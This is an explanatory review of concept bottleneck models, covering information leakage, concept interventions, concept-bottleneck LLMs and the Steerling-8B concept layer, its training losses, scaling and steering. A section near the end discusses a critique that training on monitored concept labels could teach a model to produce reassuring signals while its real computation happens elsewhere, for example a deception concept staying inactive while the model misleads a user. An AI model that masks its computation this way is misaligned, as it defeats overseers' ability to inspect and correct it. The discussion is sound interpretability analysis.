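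Soft concept values leak information because a classifier's probability depends on how far an input lies from the boundary between "yes" and "no". A 9 may look more like a 4 than a 0 does, so a classifier for 4 can give them different values even though neither is a 4. Each soft value is therefore a rough measurement of the image, which the label predictor can use. Sequential training cannot prevent this, because the label predictor still learns from the soft values. Independent training keeps the label predictor from learning to use this extra information, although the soft values still contain it.

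Missing concepts make the problem worse. Mahinpei and colleagues generated data from three independent numbers and trained models to predict whether at least two were positive. They gave the bottleneck only two concepts: whether the first number was positive and whether the second was. These concepts determine the answer only half of the time, so a model using them alone could reach at most 75% accuracy. A jointly trained bottleneck with two soft values exceeded 90%. A user would have seen two accurate, sensibly named concepts and no sign that the model was also using the third number.

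### Measuring leakage

High concept accuracy does not rule out leakage, because concept scores of 0.85 and 0.95 both count as "yes" but the difference between them can carry extra information. *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?* (2021) gave an early warning when it used methods that highlight influential parts of an image and found that the learned concepts did not correspond to anything meaningful in the input.

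Later measures compare predicted values with true labels. *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (Espinosa Zarlenga, 2026) defines two kinds of leakage using mutual information, which is how much knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. Task leakage occurs when a predicted concept value contains more information about the output than the true concept label does. Inter-concept leakage occurs when the predicted value contains more information about another concept than the true label does. In the news example, suppose half of the sports articles cover men's matches and half cover women's. Among all sports articles, the true label is always "yes" and gives 0 bits about gender, whereas the soft value identifies the gender completely and gives 1 bit.

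Researchers have to estimate mutual information when values are continuous, and the estimate depends on the tool they use. In *Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods*, Makonnen, Vandenhirtz and colleagues (2025) tested a leakage measure based on such an estimate, using artificial data with known leakage. The measure followed the expected trends, but its stability depended on the classifier used for the estimate.

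A simpler approach trains two linear classifiers to predict the output, one from the true concept labels and one from the model's predicted concept values. If the second does better, the predicted values must contain information about the output that the labels lack. *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* (2025) repeats this for different numbers of concepts and combines the gaps into one score, which is zero only if the second classifier never does better. A score of zero does not rule out leakage, because a linear classifier can miss information that is encoded nonlinearly.

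A low leakage score does not mean that a model uses its concepts. *Measuring What Matters* (2026) computed task leakage and inter-concept leakage for four designs. An energy-based model, which scores how well images, concepts and labels fit together, had almost none of either (0.0017 and 0.0000). It predicted the label from the image rather than from the concepts, so no extra information had to leak through the concept values. Leakage scores therefore need to be read alongside a test of what happens when someone changes a concept.

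### When a correction makes the prediction worse

Setting "fur" to 1 in a photograph of a dog can turn the prediction into "cat", even though the dog has fur. Havasi and colleagues point out that a correction deletes any other information the soft value contained. The label predictor receives either less information than before or a false signal. Whether the prediction improves depends on whether the corrected concept helps more than the lost information did.

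Besides leakage, corrections can fail because a correct value is off-distribution. For example, a label predictor trained on values such as 0.85 and 0.95 may never have seen an exact 1. In the joint and sequential bird models, the label predictor took unbounded scores as input instead of probabilities. Koh and colleagues corrected a concept by moving its score to the 5th or 95th percentile of the training values, which keeps the score within the range seen in training but is somewhat arbitrary. When they connected the label predictor to probabilities instead, corrections worked better, but the error without corrections rose from 19.9% to 22.4%.

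They also found that corrections to the x-ray models helped less when the label predictor was linear than when it was a small nonlinear network, and they could not explain why. Designers often choose a linear predictor because its response to an edit is easy to calculate, but being able to calculate the new score does not make it correct.

### Hard values and other remedies

An ideal concept value would contain everything about its concept and nothing else. *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) calls these properties sufficiency and minimality. Training a value to match its label encourages sufficiency but does little to remove other information.

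The most direct remedy is to use hard values, either 0 or 1, so the difference between 0.85 and 0.95 disappears. Havasi and colleagues train the two networks independently on true labels and, when the concept predictor is uncertain, average the label predictor's outputs over the possible combinations of concepts. This prevents the label predictor from learning to use extra information encoded in the soft values, but it usually lowers accuracy.

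Havasi and colleagues trace the loss to two causes. The list of concepts is incomplete, and ordinary concept predictors treat concepts separately, so they cannot represent that an animal with scales is unlikely to have fur. To fix the second problem, their model predicts the concepts in sequence, each from the input and the concepts already predicted. This improved concept accuracy and accuracy after corrections, compared with both soft models and ordinary hard ones.

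Even hard values can carry a lot of information when there are many of them. Mahinpei and colleagues divided images of the digits 0, 1, 6 and 7 by random boundaries and treated the side of each boundary an image fell on as a yes-or-no concept. These concepts mean nothing to a person. The table shows how accurately networks could use them to tell odd digits from even ones.

| Number of random concepts | Accuracy from hard values | Accuracy from soft values |
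|---|---|---|
| 1 | 55.8% | 59.2% |
| 2 | 65.3% | 71.6% |
| 10 | 73.3% | 82.7% |
| 100 | 78.3% | 92.4% |

The experiment shows that a model can predict well through a hard bottleneck whose concepts have no meaningful relation to the task. The definition based on mutual information does not necessarily count this as leakage, because the true labels would be just as informative as the hard values. One response is to limit how many concepts may contribute to a prediction.

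Other remedies try to keep soft values. Lockhart, Marchesotti and colleagues report in *Towards learning to explain with concept bottleneck models* that Monte Carlo dropout, which runs a network repeatedly with random neurons switched off, can produce soft values without leaked information. Forcing the values to be uncorrelated is less effective. When Mahinpei and colleagues tested a method that does this, they could still predict each concept from the parts of the hidden state assigned to the others. Uncorrelated quantities can still be closely related. For example, if x is equally likely to be −1, 0 or 1, its correlation with x² is zero, even though x determines x².

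### Embeddings and unlabelled channels

When important concepts are missing, a strict bottleneck has to lose accuracy. Havasi and colleagues measure how much is missing with a completeness score:

completeness = I(output; concepts) / I(output; concepts and input)

Here I stands for mutual information. In the example with three numbers, the two concepts provide on average half a bit of information about the output and the full input provides one bit, so completeness is 0.5. Wider designs recover the missing half bit by giving the label predictor more than one number per concept.

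Concept embedding models represent each concept as a vector. The network computes one vector for "present" and one for "absent" from the input, then mixes them according to the concept's probability. Correcting a concept selects one of the two vectors. Because both depend on the input, they can carry other details about it that survive the correction. Gao and colleagues say that a linear label predictor preserves the clear attribution of a standard bottleneck. It does let us add up each vector's contribution, but the predictor can still use information in a vector that is unrelated to its concept. *Measuring What Matters* reports about twice as much leakage in concept embeddings as in a standard bottleneck (0.098 against 0.052 for task leakage, and 0.024 against 0.012 between concepts), based on a single training run of each design.

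Another option is to add an unlabelled residual channel, or side channel, alongside the named concepts. Zabounidis, Oguntola and colleagues (2023) note that these channels improve performance but introduce leakage. Koh and colleagues had already warned that the channel can duplicate a named concept, as it did with Mediterranean cooking in the earlier "olive" example.

Havasi and colleagues limit their channel to a few yes-or-no values and train a small network to predict these values from the named concepts. A user can replace the channel's real values with the predicted ones, so that the model's output depends only on the named concepts. This is useful when a full explanation matters more in some cases than in others, though the user loses the channel's extra accuracy each time. Comparing the model's outputs with the real and predicted values shows how much it relies on the channel.

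Espinosa Zarlenga argues that designers should control where leakage goes instead of trying to eliminate it. On this account, leakage is benign if the extra information makes up for what the concept list lacks and if the information about each named concept sits in the part that a correction changes.

The evidence comes mainly from the bird dataset with only 22 concepts. Several leaky designs, including concept embeddings and small unlabelled channels, responded to corrections about as well as an independently trained bottleneck, or better. Others barely improved when corrected, including a model with a large unlabelled channel of 500 values. Espinosa Zarlenga retrained that model with an extra penalty for errors made after simulated corrections. It then improved when corrected, and even before any corrections it identified 73.3% of birds correctly, compared with 47.6% for the independent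 bottleneck. On average, 4.3 of each species' five most heavily weighted inputs were also among the independent model's top five, compared with 2.0 without the penalty.

These results refute the claim that leakage always makes corrections fail. They are weaker evidence about steering, because each correction sets a concept to its true value, which agrees with the rest of the input. Steering often sets a concept to a value that contradicts the input, as when a user wants a casual text made formal or removes a concept that is plainly present. The unlabelled values still describe the original input and can counteract the edit, so a model that passes every correction test can still respond poorly to steering of this kind.

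### Bottlenecks in models that generate

Generating images or text requires far more information than classifying them. The concepts "bird" and "red wings" may be enough to identify a species, but they do not determine the position of every feather. Ismail and colleagues therefore introduced concept bottleneck generative models in 2024. As Madsen and colleagues describe them, these models compute a set of known concepts and an unknown part from the input, and generate the output from both. The known concepts are learned from labels, and the unknown part learns whatever else the output requires.

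Ismail and colleagues added an orthogonality loss to keep the known and unknown parts separate. This training penalty pushes the unknown part's vectors to be perpendicular to those of the known concepts. It discourages the parts from sharing a direction, but it does not ensure that they contain different information. Suppose the known vector is (1, 0) for a Mediterranean recipe and (−1, 0) for any other, while the unknown vector is (0, 1) for a Mediterranean recipe and (0, −1) for any other. The two vectors are always perpendicular, yet either one is enough to tell whether the recipe is Mediterranean. If a user reverses the known vector, the unknown one still encodes the original answer. Steerling-8B also has a residual channel, so the same problem could arise there.

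### Concept Bottleneck Large Language Models

Early concept bottlenecks for language handled only classification. Text Bottleneck Models asked GPT-4 to score every concept in every text and fed the scores to a linear predictor. This was too expensive for large datasets, and the concept values came from an outside model. Sun, Oikarinen and colleagues (2024), in *Concept Bottleneck Large Language Models*, instead turned a pretrained language model into one with its own concept layer. Their method for classification has five steps:

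1. ChatGPT lists concepts for each class, such as features of positive and of negative reviews.
2. A sentence-embedding model, which turns texts into vectors so that similar meanings lie close together, scores the similarity between each text and each concept. These scores serve as concept labels.
3. An automatic correction sets a label to zero if it is negative or if the concept belongs to a different class from the text.
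4. The language model and the concept layer learn to reproduce the corrected labels.
5. A linear layer learns to predict the class from the concept values, with a penalty that keeps most of its weights at zero.

Scoring by similarity makes the method affordable. Asking a language model about all 476 concepts in the 560,000 training texts of DBpedia, a dataset of encyclopedia entries, would take about 267 million queries. Similarity scoring took 1.6 hours. The table shows classification accuracy for models built on RoBERTa, a language model from 2019:

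| Dataset | Concepts | Without label correction | With label correction | Ordinary fine-tuned model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST2 (film reviews) | 208 | 90.1% | 94.1% | 94.6% |
| Yelp (business reviews) | 248 | 93.1% | 98.1% | 97.8% |
| AG News | 216 | 90.1% | 94.5% | 95.1% |
| DBpedia | 476 | 98.3% | 99.3% | 99.2% |

The third step accounts for nearly all of the recovered accuracy, but it also puts the answer into the concept labels. If a positive restaurant review complains about slow service, and "slow service" is on the negative list, the review's label for that concept becomes zero. The concept layer then learns something closer to "slow service in a negative review". Comparing predicted values with these labels would not detect the problem, because the labels contain the extra information. Some of the improvement may come from removing labelling mistakes, but the accuracy figures cannot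 show how much.

According to *Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026), image models that don't use human concept labels often take their labels from CLIP, a model that matches images with text, so their concepts are only as accurate as CLIP is at identifying what an image contains.

For text generation, Sun and colleagues placed the concept layer before the output layer. A user steers the model by setting the value of a concept neuron, which changes each logit in proportion to the neuron's weight on that logit. They report that the models performed as well as standard ones. They also built a chatbot that can detect toxic requests and lets users control its responses through the same neurons.

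These models also have an unlabelled pathway, because a few hundred concepts cannot determine every word. Sun and colleagues used adversarial training to remove concept information from this pathway. They trained a classifier to detect the concepts in the pathway, and trained the pathway to make the classifier fail. Koh and colleagues suggested something similar in 2020. Adversarial training addresses the duplication that perpendicular vectors leave in place, but only as far as the classifier can detect it. A different or stronger classifier might still find the concept, and so might the output layer.

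The concept lists are also short, with between 208 and 476 concepts per classification model, and narrow, because each list was chosen for one dataset. *Concept Layers* (2025) criticises the approach for depending on an outside language model for its concepts and for being tied to particular tasks. A general-purpose model would need a much larger list and labels for ordinary text. The automatic correction would not work for such a model, because it requires every text to belong to a known class.

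## A concept layer inside an 8-billion-parameter language model

Guide Labs' Steerling-8B is the largest test so far of building a concept layer into a general-purpose language model from the start of training. It has 33,732 named concepts, with labels on more than a trillion tokens of web pages, papers and code. Guide Labs released the weights in February 2026 and a technical report in June. The company also sells the model through a product called Clarity, so most of the evidence for the design comes from people with a commercial interest in it.

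### Labelling a trillion tokens

Madsen and colleagues found no existing list of concepts that covered web text, mathematics and code, so they built one with an automated system called Atlas. They took 6.6 million documents and cut them into 44 million chunks of whole sentences, about 150 tokens long for most texts and 256 for mathematics and code. The process then had three stages:

1. A language model, Mistral-Small-3.1-24B, wrote 10 to 15 short tags for each chunk, covering matters such as topic, purpose and tone. This produced about 14 million different tags.
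2. A clustering algorithm sorted the tags into 80,000 groups by meaning, so that "missing pet" and "missing dog" fell together. The team discarded about 17,000 incoherent groups, had Mistral name the others, and merged near-duplicates until 33,000 or so remained.
3. A small classifier learned to predict the concepts from a chunk's text. It then labelled the whole training corpus, about 11 billion chunks.

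Nearly all the concepts are topics. Only about 80 describe tone, 38 mark references to demographic groups, and 8 relate to AI alignment. The model therefore has far fewer named controls for steering a text's style than for steering its subject.

The labels became less accurate at each stage. Mistral graded samples on a scale of 1 to 5, where 3 means the concept is moderately present in the chunk. The tags averaged 3.62, the merged concepts 3.50, and the classifier's predictions, which supplied the training labels, 2.94. Human graders scored small samples of the tags and concepts about 0.4 higher than Mistral did. Madsen and colleagues count a grade of 2, "weakly present", as a success, so their success rates of over 95% can include many labels for concepts that are only weakly present.

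### What people made of the names

Mistral could have given a plausible name to a group of tags that no person would recognise as a concept. To check for this, Madsen and colleagues listed the words most typical of each concept, using a ratio called lift:

lift = (word's frequency in chunks with the concept) / (word's frequency in all chunks)

If "olive" makes up 1 in 200 words in chunks about Mediterranean cooking and 1 in 20,000 words overall, its lift is 100.

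Nine people tried to name 100 concepts from these word lists alone. They judged that the words formed a recognisable concept in 55% of responses, were unsure in 27%, and saw mostly noise in 17%. Eight people then graded possible names for 34 of the concepts, without knowing where each name came from. Atlas names averaged 3.98 out of 5, and names written by other participants averaged 3.50. Names borrowed from similar concepts scored 2.72 or less, so the graders did not approve every plausible name.

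The study shows that Mistral is good at naming lists of words. It doesn't test whether the classifier attached the names to the right chunks, and it covers 34 concepts, about one in a thousand of the full list. If 17% of the full list is also noisy, several thousand concepts have no recognisable theme in their most characteristic words.

### From hidden state to logits

Steerling-8B is a diffusion language model, so it fills in masked tokens instead of always predicting the next one. It works through a text in blocks of 64 tokens and can fill the positions within a block in any order. Madsen and colleagues chose this design partly because it teaches the model to recognize missing words, which helps when measuring the effect of removing a word from the input. The concept layer also works in ordinary next-token models.

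In the concept layer, two small networks read the final hidden state h. One gives each known concept, meaning one of the 33,732 with a name and labels, an activation k between 0 and 1. The other gives an activation u to each of 101,196 unknown concepts, which have no labels and which the model develops for itself during training. Every concept also has its own learned vector, K for a known concept and U for an unknown one, of the same length as the hidden state. The layer computes:

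known part = k₁K₁ + k₂K₂ + … (over all known concepts)

unknown part = u₁U₁ + u₂U₂ + … (over all unknown concepts)

residual = h − known part − unknown part

The output layer receives the sum of the three parts. Because the output layer is linear, the logit of a token y splits in the same way:

logit of y = known part · W_y + unknown part · W_y + residual · W_y

Each known concept contributes its activation times K · W_y. Later in training, the layer keeps only the 32 strongest known concepts and the 128 strongest unknown ones for each token, so an explanation lists at most 160 concepts.

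Suppose the model is about to fill in a word of a recipe, and only two known concepts are active. The logit of "olive" might break down like this:

| Part | Activation | K · W for "olive" | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mediterranean cooking | 0.8 | 2.0 | 1.6 |
| Formal tone | 0.5 | −0.2 | −0.1 |
| All unknown concepts | | | 0.5 |
| Residual | | | 0.2 |
| Logit of "olive" | | | 2.2 |

Setting the activation for Mediterranean cooking to 0 removes 1.6 from the logit for "olive", leaving 0.6. A user can work this out from the table without running the model again. The odds of "olive" fall by a factor of about 5 relative to any token whose logit stays the same.

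The residual is the original hidden state h minus the two concept parts, so the three parts always add up to h. Without an edit, the finished model therefore gives the same output as if h went straight to the output layer. Steerling-8B lets everything in the hidden state reach the output, unlike a strict concept bottleneck. An edit works only if the residual keeps its old value, because recomputing the residual would exactly cancel the change.

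For the same reason, an exact sum is not evidence that the concepts mean anything. Random activations and random vectors would also give an exact sum, because the residual would make up the difference. Whether the known part contains the named concepts, and whether it affects the output, depends on training.

### Four losses and a supply of true labels

Madsen and colleagues train the model to minimise the sum of four losses, with equal weights:

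- The language-modelling loss is lower when the model predicts the masked tokens well.
- The concept loss is lower when the activations of the known concepts match the labels.
- The reconstruction loss trains the unknown part to equal what is left of h after subtracting a known part computed from the labels. This leaves less for the residual to carry.
- The independence loss penalises covariance between the known and unknown parts, which is the tendency of their numbers to rise and fall together.

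Concept labels apply to a whole chunk rather than to single tokens, so the concept loss uses the probability that a concept appears at least once in the chunk. This probability is 1 minus the product of (1 − k) over the chunk's masked tokens, where k is the concept's activation at each token. Activations of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.7 give 1 − 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.3 ≈ 0.78, so one token with a high activation is enough to match the label. The formula treats every unlabeled concept as absent, so if the classifier missed a concept that is in the text, training pushes that concept's activation down.

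The reconstruction and independence losses update only the network for the unknown concepts, so they can't change the transformer's hidden states to make known and unknown concepts easier to separate.

The predicted activations are unreliable early in training, and later the model could use them to pass extra information to the output, the same leakage seen in smaller bottlenecks. Madsen and colleagues countered both problems by sometimes replacing the predicted known part with one computed from the labels. They did this every time at first, half the time from the midpoint of pretraining, and never by the end of mid-training, a second phase of 150 billion tokens. Koh and colleagues' independent training used true labels throughout, but a language model also has to learn to work with its own predictions because users' texts have no labels.

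In a test on a 1.5-billion-parameter model, reducing the share of true labels to zero during pretraining did not affect benchmark scores. However, the concepts' vectors matched their names less well, scoring about 2.6 out of 5, compared with 3.7 when true labels still replaced half of the predictions.

### Why the residual stayed

An earlier version of the design had no residual and passed only the known and unknown parts to the output layer. In *Scaling Interpretable Language Models to 8 Billion Parameters*, Ismail, Nguyen and Adebayo (2025) reported that its benchmark results almost overlapped with those of ordinary models, and they called interpretability a "fixed tax".

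The later comparison, in which Madsen and colleagues trained 1.5-billion-parameter models with and without the residual, was less favourable. The model without it had a clearly higher loss from the beginning. Its accuracy on HellaSwag, a test of choosing the most sensible continuation of a text, levelled off at about 31% instead of 36% (guessing gives 25%). They could not tell how much this gap would grow in larger models, so they kept the residual. To discourage the model from relying on it, they randomly dropped part of it during training, at a rate of 10% in pretraining and 30% in mid-training.

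Guide Labs' *Steerling-8B* (2026), the announcement of the weights, reports that removing the residual from the finished model had only a small effect on several benchmarks. This suggests that the dropout worked, at least for multiple-choice questions. The result doesn't contradict the smaller experiment, where the model had no residual at any point in training.

### What the concept layer costs in capability

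To measure the cost, Madsen and colleagues trained four families of models: next-token and diffusion models, each with and without the concept layer. For each of several compute budgets they trained models of different sizes, estimated the lowest loss that the budget could achieve, and fitted a power law:

lowest loss = a × compute^α

A more negative α means the loss falls faster as compute grows. A second fitted formula estimates the loss that would remain with unlimited parameters and data. The brackets give 90% intervals.

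| Family | α | Fall in loss for 10 times the compute | Estimated remaining loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Next-token | −0.060 (−0.062 to −0.058) | 13% | 1.86 (1.52 to 1.93) |
| Next-token with concepts | −0.070 (−0.072 to −0.067) | 15% | 1.19 (0.49 to 1.59) |
| Diffusion | −0.053 (−0.057 to −0.049) | 11% | 2.66 (1.95 to 2.84) |
| Diffusion with concepts | −0.072 (−0.075 to −0.069) | 15% | 1.94 (0.14 to 2.47) |

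In their summary of the results, Madsen and colleagues say that models with and without concepts improve at the same rate, with a small constant gap. But the fitted exponents show that models with the concept layer improve faster and would eventually overtake the ordinary ones if the trend continued. The technical report attributes this to the list of concepts being the same for every model. The layer therefore accounts for about 89% of the parameters in the smallest models and only 4% at 8 billion, which puts small models at a disadvantage that shrinks as they grow. The study is good evidence against a penalty that increases over the range tested, but the shrinking disadvantage makes it hard to tell what penalty would remain in a large model, and the intervals for the remaining loss are too wide to determine it.

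The range is also narrower than the "three orders of magnitude" of compute in the report's abstract. The four families cover budgets from 6 × 10¹⁸ to 3 × 10²⁰ operations, a factor of about 50. Only Steerling-8B, at 7.6 × 10²², extends the range further, and it has no counterpart without the concept layer. The second formula, fitted to the small models, predicted a loss of 2.61 for Steerling-8B, and the actual loss was 2.72. A simple power law would have been less accurate, predicting 2.25. The result shows that the performance of models with concept layers is fairly predictable, but it doesn't show how an ordinary model would have performed with the same data and compute.

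The table offers a rougher comparison of open models of similar size, using their average scores on seven benchmarks of knowledge, reasoning and mathematics. All of these models score well below today's best.

| Model | Training compute relative to Steerling-8B | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Steerling-8B | 1 | 51.6 |
| Llama 2 7B | about 2 | 48.2 |
| DeepSeek 7B | about 2 | 49.3 |
| LLaDA 8B | about 2 | 61.8 |
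| OLMo 2 7B | about 4 | 67.3 |
| Gemma 1 7B | about 5 | 60.4 |
| Llama 3 8B | about 16 | 60.0 |

Steerling-8B scores about 11% below the peers' average of 57.8 but used less compute than any of them. It beats two of the three models nearest to it in compute. The third, LLaDA 8B, is also a diffusion model and scores ten points higher than Steerling-8B. After instruction tuning, which trains a model to answer requests, Steerling-8B averaged 33.6 on a different set of six tests, where five peers scored between 27.9 and 55.4.

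The models also differ in their data and training, so these gaps don't isolate the effect of the concept layer. Madsen and colleagues attribute some of Steerling-8B's weaknesses to choices unrelated to interpretability. Only slightly more than 100 billion of its 1.2 trillion pretraining tokens were mathematics or code. The researchers also raised the share of masked tokens during pretraining until the model saw little of each text, and its score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, fell by about a quarter from its peak. When they briefly continued training from the pretrained model, heavy masking gave an MMLU score of 28.0%, while a uniform mix of masking levels gave 41.6%.

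### Four measures of interpretability

Madsen and colleagues track interpretability with four numbers. The first two are the concept loss and the independence loss, measured on new texts. The third, concept contribution, is the share of a logit that comes from concepts rather than the residual, with negative contributions counted as positive. For the fourth, known concept alignment, a judge model rates from 1 to 5 how well the tokens that a concept's vector raises most match the concept's name.

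All four improved with compute in both families that had a concept layer. The table compares a forecast from the small diffusion models with the results for Steerling-8B.

| Measure | Better when | Forecast | After pretraining | After mid-training | After instruction tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concept loss | lower | 0.002 | 0.002 | 0.002 | 0.002 |
| Independence loss | lower | 2.16 | 1.91 | 1.55 | 2.86 |
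| Concept contribution | higher | 0.915 | 0.851 | 0.876 | 0.893 |
| Known concept alignment | higher | 3.87 | 3.73 | 3.77 | 3.81 |

A concept loss of 0.002 is weak evidence that the model detects concepts well, because it is an average over 33,732 concepts, nearly all of which are absent from any given chunk. In the validation sample, the classifier assigned about eight concepts per chunk. A model that ignored the text and gave every concept a probability of 8 in 33,732 would also score about 0.002. Guide Labs reports better evidence that, given one text with a concept and one without it, the model ranks the text with the concept higher about 96% of the time.

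The concept contribution of 0.876 counts known and unknown concepts together. In the recipe example, the known part contributes 1.5, the unknown part 0.5 and the residual 0.2, which gives (1.5 + 0.5) / 2.2 = 0.91. If the known part contributed 0.1 and the unknown part 1.9, the result would still be 0.91, so a high score doesn't show that the known concepts account for most of the prediction.

The unknown concepts, which make up three-quarters of the total, were named only after training. *Discovering Human-understandable Concepts in Steerling-8B* (2026) describes how Guide Labs looked at the tokens each concept raises most and labelled it if those tokens shared a theme. Some are easy to recognise, such as British spellings, typing errors and broken Unicode characters. The unknown concepts mostly scored between 0.20 and 0.30 on a coherence measure computed from the model's representations,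 compared with 0.35 to 0.45 for known concepts. They have a fixed place in the architecture and an exact effect on the logits, but people still have to discover what they mean, as with the features of a sparse autoencoder.

Known concept alignment is the most persuasive of the four because no loss in pretraining directly rewards it. The concept loss trains the model to detect when a concept is present, and the language-modelling loss trains it to predict tokens, yet the concepts' vectors came to favour tokens that suit them. One weakness is that the judge is the same Mistral model that wrote the tags and named the concepts, so its judgements may repeat mistakes in those tags and names.

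### Entanglement between known and unknown concepts

The independence loss stayed near zero for the first two-thirds of pretraining, rose sharply to about 2.7, and ended at 1.91. The rise means that the unknown part had begun to vary with the known part, so setting a known concept to zero may leave some of its influence in place, as in the earlier "olive" example.

Madsen and colleagues point to two changes that coincided with the rise in independence loss. Masking had become heavy, and the model was relying more on its own concept predictions and less on true labels. Neither change had caused a visible problem in their small experiments. In mid-training they returned to uniform masking, stopped using true labels, and added a penalty for covariance between the known part and the residual. The loss fell to 1.55 while true labels were being removed, so their absence is unlikely to be the whole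 explanation. It then rose to 2.86 during instruction tuning, when masking was still uniform, so heavy masking can't be the whole explanation either.

Changes in scale may account for part of this. The loss is based on covariance rather than correlation, so it depends on the lengths of the vectors as well as on how closely they are related. Doubling the length of both parts multiplies the loss by 16. The concepts supplied a growing share of each logit in the final third of pretraining, so the concept parts may have become larger.

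The same problem affects the claim that larger models keep known and unknown concepts further apart. The forecast in the table uses only total compute, and Steerling-8B was less entangled than it predicted. A second forecast, which treats parameter count and amount of data separately and fits the small models more closely, predicted 0.62, and Steerling-8B was more than twice as entangled as that.

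Even a loss of zero would rule out only linear dependence, not relations such as that between x and x². Madsen and colleagues argue that a linear measure is the right one because the output layer is linear, so linearly independent parts contribute separately to each logit. This argument is reasonable for explaining a prediction but weaker for removing a concept, because the transformer and the network for unknown concepts are nonlinear. They can preserve information about the concept in a form that the measure doesn't detect, and the unknown part can then keep making the same words more likely.

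### Where linearity holds

Madsen and colleagues write that they build the linear representation hypothesis into their architecture instead of hoping that it holds. This is correct from the concept layer to the logits, where the contributions of different concepts add and doubling an activation doubles its contribution. Hewitt's direction changed its meaning with strength, which can't happen in this last step.

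However, length represents certainty rather than intensity, as in Liu and colleagues' account, because the concept loss trains each activation to be the probability that a concept is present. Activations also can't exceed 1.

The architecture places no such constraint on the 32 transformer layers before the concept layer. Those layers could represent weekdays as separate states around a ring, or combine two concepts to produce an effect that neither produces alone, and the concept layer would receive only the result.

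The exact prediction also covers only one step of generation. Suppose a user sets Mediterranean cooking to zero for one token, and the model writes "butter" instead of "olive". To fill in the next token, the model processes the whole text and computes new activations, and the rest of the recipe may make Mediterranean cooking highly active again. Keeping it at zero throughout removes its direct contribution at every step, but the user still cannot calculate the final text in advance. Guide Labs' steering method also adds a concept's vector to the hidden states in earlier layers, so its effect passes through nonlinear layers, as with an ordinary steering vector.

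### Does training on labels only create an appearance?

Soon after the release, a forum post titled *Steerling-8B* objected that the concept loss is a case of "The Most Forbidden Technique", which means training a model on the signals people use to monitor it. A model trained this way may learn to produce reassuring signals while its real computation happens elsewhere. The post argues that Steerling-8B could therefore look interpretable even if its concepts had no causal effect on its decisions.

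In the logit sum, an active concept affects a token's score unless its vector's dot product with the token's output row is zero, and changing the concept's activation changes the score by a known amount. The design therefore meets Madsen and colleagues' condition of nativeness.

But the sum would be equally exact if every known concept contributed almost nothing. The model could satisfy the concept loss with accurate activations while the unknown concepts and the residual determined which words it produced. The alignment scores are some evidence against this because many concept vectors favour the right tokens, but they don't show how much those vectors contribute in practice. Guide Labs could show this by reporting the contribution of the known concepts alone and how well the model predicts text without them.

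The labels also describe what a text is about, which may differ from what the model is doing. An activation for deception could match its label in every article about fraud and still stay low when the model misleads a user in a message about another topic. The exact sum would then correctly show that the deception concept contributed little to the message.

An outside test gives some support to the sceptics. In *Interpretability without actionability*, Basu, Patel and colleagues (2026) tried to correct the model's mistakes in spotting medical emergencies and found that editing relevant concepts worked no better than editing random ones. They attribute this to the concepts' low activations, 99.92% of which were below 0.01. But the layer is designed to use only 32 of its 33,732 concepts, and the remaining 0.08% amounts to 27, so mostly low activations are to be expected. The unedited model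 was also barely better than chance at the task, so it may have had little medical judgement for any edit to bring out.

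## Training a model to respond to interventions

Steerling-8B has a vector for every named concept, but it did not steer reliably at the end of pretraining. Madsen and colleagues tested a late checkpoint on 72 randomly chosen concepts. The model wrote 128 tokens from a fixed prompt, and a judge model scored the text for concept and quality. They compared steering with prompting, in which they put the concept's name and description in front of the prompt.

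| Method | Concept | Quality | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsteered | 0.033 | 1.108 | 0.065 |
| Prompting | 0.908 | 1.588 | 1.156 |
| Steering | 1.072 | 0.972 | 1.020 |

Steering put more of the concept into the text than prompting did, but it produced worse text. Most of the quality difference came from prompting, which raised quality by 0.48 over the unsteered text, while steering lowered it by 0.14. Steerling-8B had not yet learned to answer requests, and the prompt's description of the topic may have given it something coherent to write about.

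The other problem was that about a third of the concepts never activated. Their values in the concept layer stayed near zero at every steering strength. Madsen and colleagues attribute both problems to steering being off-distribution, because the model never processed a hidden state with a concept vector added to it during pretraining.

### Adding a concept's own vector

To steer towards a concept, Guide Labs takes the vector that the concept layer has learned for it and rescales it to length 1. The method then adds this vector, e, to the hidden state at every masked position, in every layer from a chosen one onwards:

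h ← h + γe

Here γ is the strength. For several concepts at once, the method adds their vectors together and rescales the sum to length 1.

The same γ has a larger effect for some concepts than for others, because their vectors line up differently with the output rows. The method therefore chooses a target τ for the largest direct effect on any token's logit and sets

γ = τ / (largest value of e · W_y over all tokens y)

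If τ is 6, a vector for Mediterranean cooking whose largest value is 2 gets a strength of 3, and a vector for formal tone whose largest value is 0.5 gets a strength of 12. Each addition then raises the score of the concept's top token by 6. The total effects can still differ, because the method repeats the addition at many layers and the layers in between change their outputs in response. A concept that is poorly aligned with the output also gets a larger addition, which moves the hidden state further from those that occurred in training.

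The concept layer's design suggests a more specific reason why some concepts never activated. One small network detects concepts in the hidden state, and a separate set of vectors writes them to the output. Pretraining teaches the network to detect a concept in text that contains it, but not to respond when someone adds the concept's output vector to the hidden state. If the network detects a concept along one direction and the output vector is perpendicular to it, adding that vector won't activate the concept at any strength.

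Steering can still change the text in that case, because everything in the hidden state reaches the output layer. If the named concept does not activate, the addition counts towards the unknown concepts or the residual. A user could therefore steer towards Mediterranean cooking, get a Mediterranean recipe, and see an explanation that doesn't mention Mediterranean cooking.

### Suppressing a concept without promoting other words

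To suppress a concept, the method adds its vector with a negative strength and also lowers the logits of the tokens that the concept favours. Subtracting the concept's contribution from every logit raises the logits of tokens that have a negative dot product with the concept's vector. When Madsen and colleagues subtracted a concept for academic and commercial publishing this way, unrelated tokens such as "problem" and "breakpoints" became more likely.

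They solved this with a gate that sets negative contributions to zero before the subtraction:

new logit of y = old logit of y − s × max(0, e · W_y)

Suppose a user suppresses Mediterranean cooking with s = 2, and the vocabulary has three tokens:

| Token | e · W_y | Original logit | Logit after plain subtraction | Logit after gated subtraction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| olive | 1.5 | 3 (67%) | 0 (4%) | 0 (9%) |
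| butter | 0 | 2 (24%) | 2 (26%) | 2 (67%) |
| invoice | −1 | 1 (9%) | 3 (71%) | 1 (24%) |

Plain subtraction makes "invoice" the most likely word in the recipe. With the gate, "olive" becomes unlikely and "butter" stays 2.7 times as likely as "invoice".

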